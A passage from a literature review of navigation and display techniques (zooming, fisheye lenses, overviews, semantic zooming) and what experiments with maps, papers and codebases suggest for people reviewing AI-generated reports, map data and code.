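In *An Evaluation of Pan&Zoom and Rubber Sheet Navigation*, Nekrasovski, Bodnar and colleagues (2006) had 40 people explore a large tree and compare how its parts connected. The interfaces used either zooming or a "rubber sheet", a focus+context technique that stretches the chosen part of the picture and squeezes the rest. Zooming was faster and took less mental effort, with or without an overview. The overview didn't improve performance, although people thought it helped.

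All the versions in this experiment kept important regions visible, at least as small landmarks. This removed one of the main weaknesses of ordinary zooming, in which those regions disappear from view. A code viewer could do something similar by keeping the catalogue function's name at the edge of the screen while the reviewer reads the invoice module.

*Pointing and Beyond* (Pietriga, Appert and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2007) used a task closer to checking, because people had to inspect objects that looked alike from a distance. Twelve people searched nine grey squares for the one with rounded corners. They had to enlarge each square and then press a key to reveal its corners. The software secretly set the number of squares each person had to inspect. If a trial called for five inspections, it rounded the corners of whichever square the person inspected fifth, so nobody could finish early by luck.

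People used zooming alone, zooming with an overview, a fisheye lens, and a DragMag, which is a window that shows an undistorted enlargement beside the area it magnifies. With each technique, their time rose steadily with the number of squares they had to inspect. The table gives the estimates in seconds.

| Technique | Fixed time | Extra time per square | Average for a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooming alone | 5.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
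| Fisheye lens | 8.2 | 2.0 | 18 |
| DragMag | 8.5 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Zooming with overview | 7.8 | 1.3 | 14.8 |

By these estimates, zooming alone is slightly faster for a single square (8.3 seconds, against 9.1 with the overview). The overview is faster from the second square on, and by the ninth it takes 19.5 seconds, against 33.9 for zooming alone. People with an overview, lens or DragMag spent longer arranging the view at the start, but could then move between squares without zooming out, much as they could with Plumlee and Ware's windows.

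People chose the wrong square in only about 1% of trials, but the task made mistakes unlikely. They knew one square was different and could see its corners clearly once they had revealed them. A reviewer of AI output doesn't know how many errors it contains, so they have to decide when to stop looking, and they may look straight at an error without recognising it.

### Why the results conflict

Focus+context was faster than zooming in three of these experiments and slower in two. The versions that people used differed a great deal, however.

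| Experiment | Faster layout | Focus+context version | Zooming version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffer and colleagues | Focus+context | Several enlarged parts at once | One enlarged part |
| Baudisch and colleagues | Focus+context | Sharp centre, coarse surroundings, no distortion | One view at a time |
| Pietriga and colleagues | Focus+context | Lens with adjustable magnification, over a picture that could also zoom | Ordinary zooming and panning |
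| Nekrasovski and colleagues | Zooming | Stretching one part squeezed the others | Landmarks always visible |
| Jakobsen and Hornbæk | Zooming | Lens with fixed magnification, over a fixed picture | Zooming within set limits |

Jakobsen and Hornbæk think magnification explains part of their disagreement with Pietriga and colleagues. Pietriga's participants could set the lens to magnify by a factor of 2 to 12. Jakobsen and Hornbæk's lens magnified by a factor of 3 on the largest display, 9 on the middle one and 27 on the smallest. At a factor of 27, moving the mouse one pixel shifts the enlarged picture 27 pixels, so it is hard to stop on a target. A weaker lens would have worked reasonably well, so the averages alone are not a good reason to reject lenses altogether.

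Label quality also affects the results. Cockburn and colleagues describe experiments by Pirolli's team with a focus+context browser that spreads a tree of files over a disc and shrinks the branches near the edge. The browser did well when the labels had a strong information scent and badly when the scent was weak, because people then had to search through the crowded edge. Most laboratory material has sensible labels, so the results may not carry over to a codebase in which an agent has given new files vague names.

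Results also depend on the task, and can differ even between similar tasks. In an experiment by Gutwin and Skopik, people steered a cursor along a narrow path faster with fisheye views than with panning, zooming or an overview. But when Jakobsen and Hornbæk's participants followed a road, they did relatively badly with the lens. Büring and colleagues found no difference in speed between a fisheye view and zooming when people searched graphs on a mobile device, but people strongly preferred the fisheye. Büring's team suggested this was because they didn't have to judge relative positions.

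Layouts also differ in how many places they can keep open at once. In a comparison of tree browsers by Plaisant and colleagues, the ordinary Windows file browser outperformed two focus+context designs when people benefited from having several branches open, for example to return to one they had already visited. A reviewer who suspects an error involving more than one part also benefits from having several places open, and the number a display can keep open may matter more to them than whether it zooms or distorts.

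How crowded the material is may matter too. Pietriga and colleagues also tried their techniques on a world map with 1,825 cities. As a hypothesis for later experiments, they suggested that an overview works better in crowded regions, where the large main window shows many readable names at once, and that lenses also work well where there are few places to inspect.

### What distortion does to a map

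A fisheye lens enlarges the centre of a picture and compresses the area around it. With the proportions of Jakobsen and Hornbæk's lens, a round lens 10 centimetres across would have a flat centre 6 centimetres across. At 3 times magnification, the centre would show a part of the map that was originally 2 centimetres across, and the 2-centimetre-wide ring around it would have to hold 4 centimetres of map on each side. A road running outwards through the ring would appear, on average, at half its normal scale, or a sixth of its scale in the centre. At 27 times magnification, the road's average scale in the ring would be about a sixty-sixth of its scale in the centre.

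The ring also distorts directions on the map, because it squeezes the map along lines from the centre and stretches it around the circle. Halfway across the weaker lens's ring, a road that crosses one of these lines at 45 degrees appears to cross it at about 69 degrees, if the squeezing is even.

The lens bends the map without tearing it, so roads that meet still meet, and a reviewer can use the lens to see what connects to what. But in the ring, a small gap may become too small to see, and the reviewer can't judge whether a road is straight, how long it is, or whether a row of houses lines up with the street.

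Zanella, Carpendale and Rounding (2002) tested several ways to help people read distorted maps. Cockburn and colleagues report that simple grid lines helped most and that shading was less effective. The lines bend with the map, so the viewer can see where the lens has squeezed it. But a grid shows the distortion without removing it, so someone checking the position of a building still needs a flat view. A DragMag provides one, although its window covers part of the map and people must divide their attention between two places.

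Distortion is less of a problem for finding things. Pietriga and colleagues noticed that participants complained about it less on the world map than with the grey squares, probably because people can still recognise a coastline when a lens bends it. A lens may therefore be good enough for finding a town but a poor choice for checking its streets.

In *Embodied Navigation in Immersive Abstract Data Visualization*, Yang, Cordeil and colleagues (2020) had participants explore clouds of data points in virtual reality by zooming or by moving through a room-sized version, with and without an overview. They left out focus+context partly because it would have misled people about distances. The overview made people more accurate in some tasks. Like the mistakes in Plumlee and Ware's experiment, this suggests that a layout can affect accuracy as well as speed.

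### Noticing a fault and explaining it

In a control room, detecting a fault means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosing it means working out the cause. If the pressure in a tank is falling, an operator can detect this from one gauge that shows the safe range. To find out whether the cause is a leak, a closed valve or a failed pump, the operator has to compare readings taken at about the same time from several parts of the plant. By the proximity compatibility principle, a simple display that makes an abnormal value stand out should be enough for detection, while diagnosis should benefit from placing related readings close together.

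One experiment in the two reviews, by Gutwin and Fedak (2004), comes close to an operator's work. People used a small screen to watch a network for failed devices, edit a picture and browse the web. Cockburn and colleagues report that switching between two levels of zoom was best for watching the network, a fisheye view was best for web navigation, and panning was slowest for everything. The fisheye may have done worse on the network because items moved as people tried to reach them. Lam and Munzner point out that the outline contained everything needed to spot a failure. The task therefore tested detection and didn't require people to explain why a device had failed.

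In Schaffer's telephone network experiment, people had to find a break and then work out a new route. They completed the whole task faster with the fisheye view. A view with several enlarged parts could plausibly help more with working out the route than with finding the break, but the total time covers both steps, so it can't confirm this.

An outline can also reveal one kind of fault and hide another. In the line-graph experiment that Lam and Munzner review, people could find the highest peak from compressed graphs, and about half of them never opened the full-sized ones. When they had to find a pattern of three peaks, they went back to the full-sized graphs because the compressed ones were not clear enough. An operator could spot a sudden spike in an outline but miss an unusual sequence of ordinary values.

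Switching between views hurts performance more under time pressure. Baudisch and colleagues ran a second experiment with a driving simulator, in which the scene kept changing. People did significantly worse with an overview and a detail view on separate screens than with the combined display. Cockburn and colleagues conclude that overview+detail may not suit fast-changing situations. Someone supervising an agent while it works can miss something by looking away, unlike a reviewer reading a finished diff.

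In the web shop, a chart of invoice totals would make the fault easy to detect, because every new total would be a hundred times too high. To find the cause, the programmer would also need to see the catalogue and invoice functions together. Before accepting the change, however, the reviewer may have no invoices to chart, and so have to look for the mismatch in the code without a symptom to start from. The reviewer could produce the symptom by running the shop on a few test orders, but not by rearranging the diff.

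### Checking machine-drawn roads and buildings

None of these experiments measured how often people accept a faulty machine-drawn road or building, so they can only indirectly guide the design of a map editor such as Rapid.

For buildings, the main benefit of a better layout is probably faster movement from one to the next. Suppose a mapper has to check 60 houses. If the times from the grey squares applied, moving between the houses and revealing each one would take a little over three minutes with zooming alone and about one minute and twenty seconds with an overview. Judging each outline for five seconds would add five minutes in either case. The overview would save about two minutes out of eight, which is useful, but it wouldn't help the mapper recognise that one long outline should be six terraced houses. An undistorted close-up of the outline over the aerial photograph would help more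 with that.

A tool could save even more time by jumping to the next house when the mapper accepts the current one. But it would stop only at houses the machine has drawn, and the mapper would lose the chance to notice a missed house on the way from one to the next. To find missing buildings, someone has to scan the photograph itself, and an overview that shades the areas already scanned would help them keep track of their progress.

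An overview is less likely to help the mapper follow roads, since it gave no advantage over zooming for that task in Jakobsen and Hornbæk's experiment. Their pulsing rings may be more useful. A ring around every road end that meets nothing would stay the same size as the mapper zoomed out, so it would still mark a 10-metre gap on a view 50 kilometres wide.

Such rings would also surround every real dead end, and a mapper who has dismissed fifty of them may dismiss the one at the broken bridge too. Nor would the rings mark the opposite fault, a false connection. If the machine joins a motorway to the minor road that crosses above it, neither road has a loose end there, but a route planner may send drivers from one to the other where there is no slip road. The mapper can find this fault only by looking at the crossing, which looks exactly like a proper junction when the map is zoomed out.

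HeiGIT asked whether validators improve machine-drawn features or simply approve them. That depends on people's judgement, which experiments on navigation times don't measure. To find out whether the layout affects that judgement, researchers could plant known faults in real map data and have mappers check similar areas with each layout. The faults should include missing houses and false junctions as well as badly drawn outlines, because a layout that makes outlines faster to check could make the other faults easier to miss. The researchers would also have to count false alarms.

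## Experiments with long documents

Most experiments on maps and networks measured how quickly people found something. Experiments on reading can also measure what people learned, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2003), in *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents*, compared three displays for scientific papers. They also logged which part of the paper was visible at each moment to see how each display changed the way people read.

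### A fisheye and an overview for scientific papers

The linear display showed a paper as ordinary scrolling text. The overview+detail display put the same text beside a miniature of the whole paper, with section headings large enough to read. A rectangle on the miniature marked the part on the screen, and people could click elsewhere on the miniature to jump there. The papers were on average 17 times as long as the text visible at once, well within the factor of 25 or 30 that Plumlee and Ware cite for a workable overview.

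The fisheye display kept the abstract, the headings, and the first and last paragraphs of each section readable. It shrank other paragraphs below readable size, and figures and tables somewhat less. This initially reduced a paper to about a quarter of its normal length. Readers could click on a shrunken part to expand it, but if it had subsections, only the beginning and end of each became readable at first. Hornbæk and Frøkjær chose to keep beginnings and ends readable because earlier research had found that sentences there are among the best guides to a passage's contents. In Furnas's terms, the display was based on a priori importance, not on distance from the reader's position.

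Twenty computing students in Copenhagen used all three displays. With each one, they read one paper to write an essay about it and answered six questions about another. The papers were 8 to 14 pages long and dealt with object-oriented software, and students had no time limit. For the essay task, they read the paper without taking notes, then wrote a page on its main ideas and a page of comments without looking back at it. They then answered six questions about details that the essay hadn't required. For the question-answering task, they kept the paper while they looked for answers, such as what it described as the biggest problem in converting older code automatically. Hornbæk graded the essays and answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which display each student had used.

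| Measure | Linear | Fisheye | Overview+detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time before the essay | 44.4 min | 37.4 min | 44.5 min |
| Essay grade (0 to 4) | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Detail questions answered correctly (of 6) | 4.20 | 3.42 | 4.58 |
| Students who preferred the display | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The fisheye saved students seven minutes per paper, but they got about one fewer detail question right. Their essays were no worse than with the linear display. The overview raised essay grades by half a point without adding reading time. It slowed students only when they looked up answers, which took 7.1 minutes per question, compared with 5.9 with the linear display. The grades for those answers were similar.

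The half-point difference is a little more than half a standard deviation, so the essay scores overlapped a good deal. Hornbæk and Frøkjær have no direct explanation for the improvement. They suggest that the miniature may have helped students organise and recall the text, or that students simply tried harder with a display they liked. The overview display also used more of the screen, because the researchers wanted the text column to be the same width in all three displays.

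### Where the students looked

According to the logs, the fisheye saved time during the start-to-finish reading. Students first spent 4.6 minutes getting their bearings, compared with about 2 minutes in the other displays, but the reading then took 26.6 minutes instead of about 37. They expanded 90% of the sections on average, so they didn't skip the shrunken parts, but those parts were visible for about 30% less of the reading time than in the other displays.

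Nine of the students said they disliked depending on an algorithm to decide what was readable, but it still influenced their reading. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that people assumed the shrunken paragraphs were unimportant and didn't reconsider after opening them.

This is a problem for anyone looking for errors. The first and last paragraphs of a section tend to summarise it, but errors aren't concentrated there. Suppose a generated report on heat pumps gives a saving of 30% in its introduction and 20% in the middle of a later section. The fisheye would shrink the paragraph with the 20% figure. Reviewers would probably open it, but give it less attention than they would in a plain document. Telling them not to trust the algorithm might not help much, because many of the students already didn't trust it.

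The logs also show that students took longer to look up answers with the overview because they kept exploring after finding them. They did so in 48% more cases than with the linear display, and for longer (2.4 minutes, against 1.6). They reached the right place no later than with the linear display, and in 54 of 120 cases they jumped straight to it by clicking on the miniature. Hornbæk and Frøkjær think the miniature attracted their attention and led them to explore more than the task required.

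Exploring beyond what is needed to answer a question could be useful in a review. A third of the questions had an answer in more than one place. Students found the answer in an average of 1.16 places per question with the overview and 1.05 with the linear display. If no question had more than two such places, students found the second, where there was one, about half the time with the overview and about one time in seven with the linear display. A reviewer of the heat pump report would need to find both savings figures to see that they disagree. The students had no deadline, though, and a busy reviewer might not explore at all.

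### Why comprehension is only a stand-in

Nobody asked the students to look for errors, so the experiment didn't directly measure detection rates. Essay grades and detail questions measure comprehension, and a reader can understand a statement without noticing that it is false. If the heat pump report gives a 30% fall in running costs but the study it cites found 13%, a reader who remembers the 30% would get full marks on a detail question despite having missed the error. Another reader could find the error by checking every source and still be unable to summarise the report.

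Comprehension probably matters most for finding errors that involve more than one part of a document, since a reader has to remember the introduction to notice that a later section contradicts it. The better essays are therefore a reason to expect that an overview would help, but a fairly weak one, because a reader who has understood a report's main argument may also find it more convincing.

A reviewer with a fixed number of hours could read 19% more papers with the fisheye, at 37.4 minutes per paper instead of 44.4. They would catch fewer errors overall if the fisheye lowered their detection rate by more than about 16%. Scores on the detail questions were 19% lower than with the linear display. If detection fell by as much, the reviewer would catch slightly fewer errors overall despite reading more papers.

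Hornbæk and Frøkjær recommend the fisheye interface mainly for urgent tasks and for deciding whether a document is worth reading. It would suit choosing which of twenty generated reports to examine first, but not examining them.

### Compressed pages and fixed thumbnails

A fisheye view can also choose which text to keep readable based on what the reader is searching for. *Fishnet, a Fisheye Web Browser with Search Term Popouts* (Baudisch, Lee and Hanna, 2004) describes a browser that always shows an entire web page. It keeps one region at a readable size and compresses everything above and below that region. When someone searches for a word, the browser highlights each occurrence and keeps it readable even in the compressed parts, so the user can scan all the results without scrolling.

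The experiment compared this fisheye browser with an overview and an ordinary linear view. People generally preferred the overview and disagreed about the fisheye, whose advantages depended strongly on the task.

The readable search terms, a cue added to a layout, suit one kind of error that spans parts of a document well. A reviewer who suspects that the heat pump report contradicts itself about savings could search for "saving" and see where each use of the word falls on the page. But the reviewer has to suspect the contradiction first, and the search would miss a passage that says "costs fell by a fifth".

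*Faster Document Navigation with Space-Filling Thumbnails* (Cockburn, Gutwin and Alexander, 2006) describes a design that drops scrolling almost entirely. It uses a simple form of zooming with two levels, a normal page for reading and a view of all the document's pages at once. People searched for particular pages in three experiments, with 13, 32 and 14 participants. In the first, they found pages faster with this design than with existing scrolling techniques. In the other two, they were faster with it than with scrollbars that had added thumbnails, for every type and length of document, especially when they returned to a page they had already visited.

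*Improving Document Navigation Using Space-Filling Thumbnails* (Alexander, 2005), an earlier account of the same project, describes a test on a 300-page book, which Alexander considered the worst case for the design. The thumbnails were still more efficient than the scrollbars. He attributes the results to spatial memory, since each page stays in the same place on the screen. *A Field Experiment of Spatially-Stable Overviews for Document Navigation* (2017) found a similar advantage when people searched documents on their own computers. In a smaller study, people often used such an overview for their own PDFs.

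Bederson's doubts about spatial memory concerned 10,000 items, and a long report has perhaps 100 pages, so these results may not contradict him. Plumlee and Ware found that people compare more thoroughly when each visit is quick, so being able to return quickly matters for a reviewer.

Thumbnails help people find a page but not judge its contents. On an ordinary 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, 300 pages in a grid of 25 by 12 would each be about 64 pixels wide and 90 high. If a page had 40 lines of text, each line would be about two pixels high. A reviewer could recognise a page with a large chart but couldn't read the chart's title. Thumbnails also move when the document changes. If an AI system adds two pages to the first chapter, every later page moves two places along.

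Still, the grid includes a thumbnail of every page, even if the thumbnails may be too small to read, so a reviewer who has opened every page knows that none was missed. Hornbæk and Frøkjær's fisheye interface also left a visible trace of whatever it shrank. A summary written by a language model can omit material without any sign that it has done so.

### Overviews written by a language model

*TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns a scientific paper into a tree of summaries. The reader sees a few key points for each section and can open a section to see the key points of its subsections and paragraphs, and finally the original text. A navigation tree on the left shows where the reader is, and a panel on the right shows figures and source material. The design combines semantic zooming with an overview. The summaries come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

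The tool asks the model to reduce each paragraph to two to five key points, totalling at most 70 words, and to copy out the passage that supports each point. It then summarizes each section from the key points of its parts, not from the text itself. Zhang and colleagues keep each input short because models tend to overlook details in long inputs.

A drawback of working in stages is that a detail lost at one stage can't return at the next. If a section has ten paragraphs with four key points each, and its own summary has five key points, the model has to merge or drop most of the forty. Those forty already omit whatever didn't fit into the paragraph summaries. If the last sentence of a paragraph says that the savings apply only to well-insulated houses, that qualification appears at the top of the tree only if every round of shortening keeps it.

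Zhang and colleagues tested TreeReader with five graduate students and researchers in computer science. Each read one review article with TreeReader and another with a standard PDF viewer, spending 5 minutes skimming and up to 25 minutes answering eight questions. After skimming, they gave TreeReader higher average ratings on all five questions about how well they had understood the paper. They had mixed reactions to using it for closer reading, and some had trouble finding specific details. On average, participants found TreeReader less demanding but didn't rate their own performance any higher.

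The study is too small to show much. The reported improvement in close reading is based on participants' ratings of how easily they understood the paper and found information. The test also put the PDF viewer at a disadvantage by excluding the usual search function. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone found errors in the summaries.

Participants rated whether each tool was "very reliable" and whether they could count on it to be correct all the time. On average, they agreed more strongly for TreeReader than for the PDF viewer. This is worrying for review, because the PDF viewer displays the paper's own words and can't misstate them, while TreeReader displays a model's version. With five people, one or two ratings could account for the difference, but it resembles the misplaced confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their green ticks.

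People may be more careful when they think of the task as checking. Before building the tool, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six other researchers, five of whom already used language models to summarise papers. All six had doubts about relying on these models for peer review, where the reader's job is to find a paper's faults, and four worried that it would lower the quality of reviews. They apparently held summaries to a higher standard for judging a paper than for learning about a subject.

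### Text with adjustable complexity

A model can write an overview at any level of detail a reader asks for. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) added a slider to a chat tool so that people could switch between five versions of each answer, from the simplest, for a college student, to the most complex, for a senior researcher. Sixteen people, mostly with a background in science or engineering, spent 15 minutes exploring an unfamiliar topic with the slider and 15 minutes on another without it. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten thought the levels should differ more.

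Panigrahi and August then tested five models on 98 scientific questions. For each question, each model had to write the five versions from a single expert-written answer. They measured the share of uncommon words, the number of separate facts, and the length of each version. All three should increase with each step up the slider.

Length nearly always rose at all four steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a longer text at every step for 97 of the 98 questions. The other measures rose much less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on uncommon words, but their share rose at all four steps for only 46% of the questions. The number of facts rose at all four steps for only 33%.

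The test is strict because a single wrong step counts as failure. Five different values in random order would pass only one time in 120, so the models were clearly responding to the instructions. They had more trouble at the top of the scale. Between the last two levels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of uncommon words for 55% of the questions, little better than chance. Another model counted the facts, and the researchers checked only 25 examples by hand, so some of the inconsistency may be counting error. Newer models may do better.

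A longer version on the slider can contain fewer facts than the shorter one before it, because the model fills the space with explanation. This differs from zooming in on an online map, where people expect more detail about the same place. The counts also don't show whether two versions contain the same facts, and two versions with twenty facts each could differ in five of them. A reviewer who reads only the most detailed version can't assume that it includes everything in the simpler ones, let alone everything in the source.

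The chat tool highlights sentences that differ substantially from the version the person was reading before. This draws attention to new material, but not to sentences the model has dropped. The tool also compares sentences by their overall similarity, so it might not highlight a sentence in which only a figure has changed, for example from 30% to 13%.

### What links to the source can reveal

TreeReader's main safeguard is a link from each key point to supporting text, which appears when the reader moves the cursor to the end of the point. If a summary says that heat pumps halved running costs but the passage says they cut costs by a fifth, the reader can see the error in seconds, without searching the paper. This puts the point and its supporting text side by side, as the proximity compatibility principle recommends.

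The link is most useful for paragraphs, because selecting one shows its original text in the panel on the right. Selecting a section shows the titles and summaries of its parts, so someone checking a claim about a whole section may be comparing one generated text with others. They have to go further down the tree to reach the paper's own words. The model also copies out the supporting passages itself. A tool could automatically check that each passage occurs in the paper, but it would be harder to check that the passage supports the point.

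Checking every link would use up the time the summaries save. A paper with 60 paragraphs would have 120 to 300 key points at the lowest level. At 15 seconds each, a reader would need 30 to 75 minutes to compare them with their sources, while the Copenhagen students read a whole paper in about 44 minutes. So people will probably check a few links and trust the rest.

Citations in generated reports present the same difficulty. With the strongest system in Du and colleagues' benchmark, a report with 50 citations would contain about three bad ones, and a reviewer who opens ten at random has about an even chance of missing all three. With the weakest system, eleven would be bad, and ten checks would very probably find at least one. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing an unreliable system than at finding the last few errors of a reliable one. Reviewers can improve their chances of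 catching serious errors by checking the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

Links lead from a statement to its source, so a reviewer who opens every link can find misstatements but not omissions. If TreeReader drops the sentence about well-insulated houses, no key point links to it. Similarly, a report's citations can all be accurate even if it leaves out a major study.

Summaries pose a further risk when an AI system wrote the document under review. A summary used for review has to preserve the document's mistakes, but the model writing it may correct them. Suppose a generated report says that running costs fell from 900 to 600 euros, "a saving of 50%". A summary that repeats the 50% shows the reviewer the error, and one that leaves it out hides it. But a model might also calculate the percentage itself and write "a saving of a third". The reviewer would then read a correct summary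 of an incorrect report, and might approve the report because of it. Summaries of code carry the same risk, since a model may describe what a function should do instead of what it does.

Links from the document back to the summary could help reviewers find omissions. If the tool shaded every passage that the summary cites, the reviewer could see which passages the summary left out and read those directly. TreeReader already collects the supporting passages that this display would need. However, most of a long document would remain unshaded, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out, and the reviewer would still have to decide which unshaded passages matter. The shading also would not show what is missing from the document itself.

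## Experiments on codebases

The parts of a codebase refer to one another by name, which gives designers of review displays an advantage they don't have with reports. A simple program can list every line that uses a price field, but only a reader or a language model can tell that two sentences in a report concern the same saving. Some displays for code follow these references to decide what to show, while others only shrink or hide lines. The older experiments used programs that people had written, while the recent ones use projects that a coding agent has changed.

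### Editors that shrink code

Smith and Cockburn (2001), in *Hidden Messages*, tested an editor that shrinks the body of each Java method (a named block of code) but leaves its first line, which gives its name and inputs, at normal size. Clicking a method's name restores its body. This is a focus+context display in which the programmer chooses what to enlarge. One version made the shrunken text just legible, another made it illegibly small, and a third shrank nothing.

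Twelve postgraduate students used all three versions on files of 160 to 200 lines and 360 to 400 lines, in a window that showed 40 lines. The table gives their average times in seconds, with the smaller files first.

| Task | Normal text | Just legible | Illegible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the type of a method's input | 8.7 / 12.8 | 7.4 / 11.2 | 6.6 / 9.9 |
| Find a particular call inside a method | 7.9 / 13.0 | 9.4 / 15.3 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
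| Find the last call inside a method, then look up what the called method returns | 12.3 / 25.5 | 12.6 / 21.9 | 13.2 / 18.2 |
| Find the longest method | 8.0 / 13.4 | 7.4 / 12.1 | 7.5 / 12.3 |

The largest saving was seven seconds, when students followed a call from one method to another in a larger file. In the smaller files, shrinking saved no time on the two tasks that required looking inside a method. Opening a method takes a click, and a file of four or five screens needs little scrolling. The students strongly preferred the just-legible text but were faster with the illegible version. Smith and Cockburn had removed the list of methods that most editors show beside the code, and programmers who have that list might gain less from shrinking.

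None of these tasks required anyone to judge whether the code was correct. In the web shop, a reviewer could quickly find the method that converts prices to cents, but would have to open it to see that it multiplies by 10 instead of 100.

Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2006), in *Evaluating a Fisheye View of Source Code*, built an editor that chooses what to shrink, using a version of Furnas's formula:

DOI(x|p) = API(x) − D_syntactic(p, x) − D_semantic(p, x)

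Here x is a line of code and p is the group of lines the programmer is reading at full size. The syntactic distance depends on how far apart x and p are in the program's nested blocks. The semantic distance is smaller if x declares something that p uses. Half of the window shows the lines in focus. The strips above and below show the highest-scoring lines from the rest of the file, with the others shrunk. The editor also gives the relevant declarations a coloured background as a cue.

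The importance term, API, starts from a fixed value for each type of line and falls with the line's depth in the program. Loops and conditions start at 30, method declarations at 20, variable declarations at 10 and closing brackets at 2. Jakobsen and Hornbæk chose these values by trying out designs with programmers. A reviewer might need different values, since a wrong constant in a variable declaration can do as much damage as a wrong condition.

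Seven students and nine professional programmers did 18 tasks, some with the fisheye editor and some with an ordinary one. Some tasks were like Smith and Cockburn's. Others required understanding the code, for example to work out whether the program protected certain variables from outside changes. People were significantly faster with the fisheye editor overall and generally preferred it, but the results depended on the type of task. Both editors showed a miniature of the whole file beside the code, so the fisheye saved time even for people who already had an overview.

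The semantic distance could help with some errors in the web shop. If the conversion method multiplies by a constant, CENTS_PER_EURO, that a line at the top of the file sets to 10, the editor would show that line close to the multiplication, and the reviewer could see the error without scrolling. The semantic distance wouldn't help with the invoice module, partly because the editor handles one file at a time. The formula also follows references only from the code in focus to the things it uses. The invoice module uses the catalogue's prices, so a reviewer reading the catalogue needs a list of the code that depends on it.

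In *Information Visualization in Programming Environments*, Jakobsen (2009) draws on three studies to argue that fisheye interfaces are useful for navigating code. Jakobsen and Hornbæk also describe in *Fisheyes in the field* how ten programmers used a fisheye editor outside the laboratory.

### Miniatures and cities

Many code editors now show a miniature of the open file, usually called a mini-map. *Using Spatial Memory to Navigate Source Code* (2006) describes an early design that puts a thumbnail of the file in the scrollbar. The design also arranges thumbnails of all the files on a desktop, so that any part of any file is one click away. Eleven experienced developers tried it in an evaluation meant to improve the design, not to measure its effects.

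Cockburn and colleagues regard even an ordinary scrollbar as a simple overview, because it shows where the reader is and how much of the document is visible. Some researchers have added marks to scrollbars for search matches or passages that someone has read or edited. For a code review, a mini-map could shade each changed line until it had appeared on the screen, but the shading would then disappear whether or not the reviewer had understood the line.

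A miniature of text shows the length and shape of files but not how they are connected. *Semantic Zoom and Mini-Maps for Software Cities* (Hansen, Bamberg and colleagues, 2025) uses ExplorViz, a tool that draws a program as a three-dimensional city. Each building is a class, which groups related methods and data, and each district is a package of classes. Yellow arcs between buildings show calls that the tool recorded while the program was running.

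Hansen and colleagues added semantic zooming to this city. Districts open as the viewer approaches, revealing their buildings and markers on them for individual methods. The districts close again as the viewer moves away, and the tool combines their arcs. Sixteen people, mostly computer science students, did two tasks with semantic zooming and two without. They were faster with it on two of the four tasks and slower on the other two, but their times varied too much to support a conclusion. On one task, one person took 364 seconds and nobody else took more than 145. In a group of seven or nine people, that one result adds at least 24 seconds to the average. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the version with semantic zooming.

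That task is the closest of the four to reviewing. Participants had to say which classes a change to a class called "Vet" might affect, and the web shop's reviewer should ask the same question about the catalogue. They took longer on it than on the other tasks, and they named different classes. The arcs could help answer this question, but ExplorViz can hide some of them depending on how many calls they represent, and it might hide the link to a rarely used part of the invoice module. If the module didn't run during the recording, ExplorViz would have no calls from it to draw.

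Hansen and colleagues also added a mini-map, a small view of the city from above that takes up about 4% of the screen. Fourteen people tried it, alone and in pairs, and none called it obstructive or useless. They considered it more helpful for a larger program. The researchers did not test a version without the mini-map, so they could not tell whether it improved performance. Many participants in both studies knew the person who ran them and may have been more generous as a result.

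### CodeZoom

*Code Semantic Zooming* (Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su, 2025) introduces CodeZoom, which is for people who build software with a coding agent. It puts a layer of pseudocode between the person and the code. Pseudocode describes a program's logic in ordinary language with a few programming words, such as "if" and "while". CodeZoom is a set of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes all the descriptions.

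Each folder gets a navigation file that lists the purpose of every file and outlines the order in which the program uses them. Each code file gets a pseudocode file that states the code's goal in one sentence, lists the files the code depends on, and describes the steps it carries out. If a step is too vague, the user can ask the agent to expand it. In one example from a puzzle game, a line about the computer player becomes five lines that explain how it chooses a move. The user can also edit the pseudocode, and the agent then changes the code to match. It writes new pseudocode from the new code so the user can check whether the code now does what they asked.

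Moving from the navigation file to the pseudocode and then to the code is semantic zooming. Expanding one step while the others stay brief is closer to focus+context.

Ba and colleagues compared CodeZoom with ordinary Claude Code, using the same language model for both. Master's students in computing each did the same two tasks with both tools. They built the number puzzle 2048 from scratch, and they added settings to InstructLab, an existing open-source project for training language models. Half of the students started with CodeZoom and half with Claude Code.

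The students rated their understanding of the code at 5.5 out of 7 with CodeZoom and 3.35 with Claude Code. The difference was even larger on multiple-choice questions about the code, where they got 18 of 32 answers right after using CodeZoom and 3 of 32 after using Claude Code. Only 16 of the 26 students who attended answered these questions, because the researchers added them after the first week, when ten students had already taken part. Each of the 16 answered two questions after each tool. Each question had eight options, so random guessing would produce about four correct answers out of 32, and the students did no better than that after using Claude Code.

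Only one of the two questions was about the participants' own implementations, although Ba and colleagues describe both that way. For that question, students had to identify the algorithm that the computer player in their 2048 game used, and ten answered correctly after CodeZoom and one after Claude Code. The other question was about where InstructLab got a certain setting before the student changed anything, so it concerned code somebody else had written. Eight students answered it correctly after CodeZoom and two after Claude Code.

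Doing the same tasks twice could have helped students with the second tool, so Ba and colleagues also compared only the tool that each student used first. The eight students who started with CodeZoom gave ten correct answers out of 16, and the eight who started with Claude Code gave one out of 16. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from practice and may have more to do with what the students read. The example navigation file for 2048 describes one folder as containing "expectimax search", an algorithm. A student whose file had a similar entry could answer the first question from that line alone. Claude Code can also explain which algorithm it has used, but its users had less reason to ask.

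The students also completed the InstructLab task more often with CodeZoom (89%) than with ordinary Claude Code (59%), which often failed by changing the wrong files. People may have used the descriptions to direct the agent to the right place, but the agent worked with the descriptions too, so the improvement may come as much from better instructions for the agent as from better oversight. CodeZoom required more mental effort, and nine of the 26 students criticised revising code through it, mainly because editing pseudocode by hand was cumbersome.

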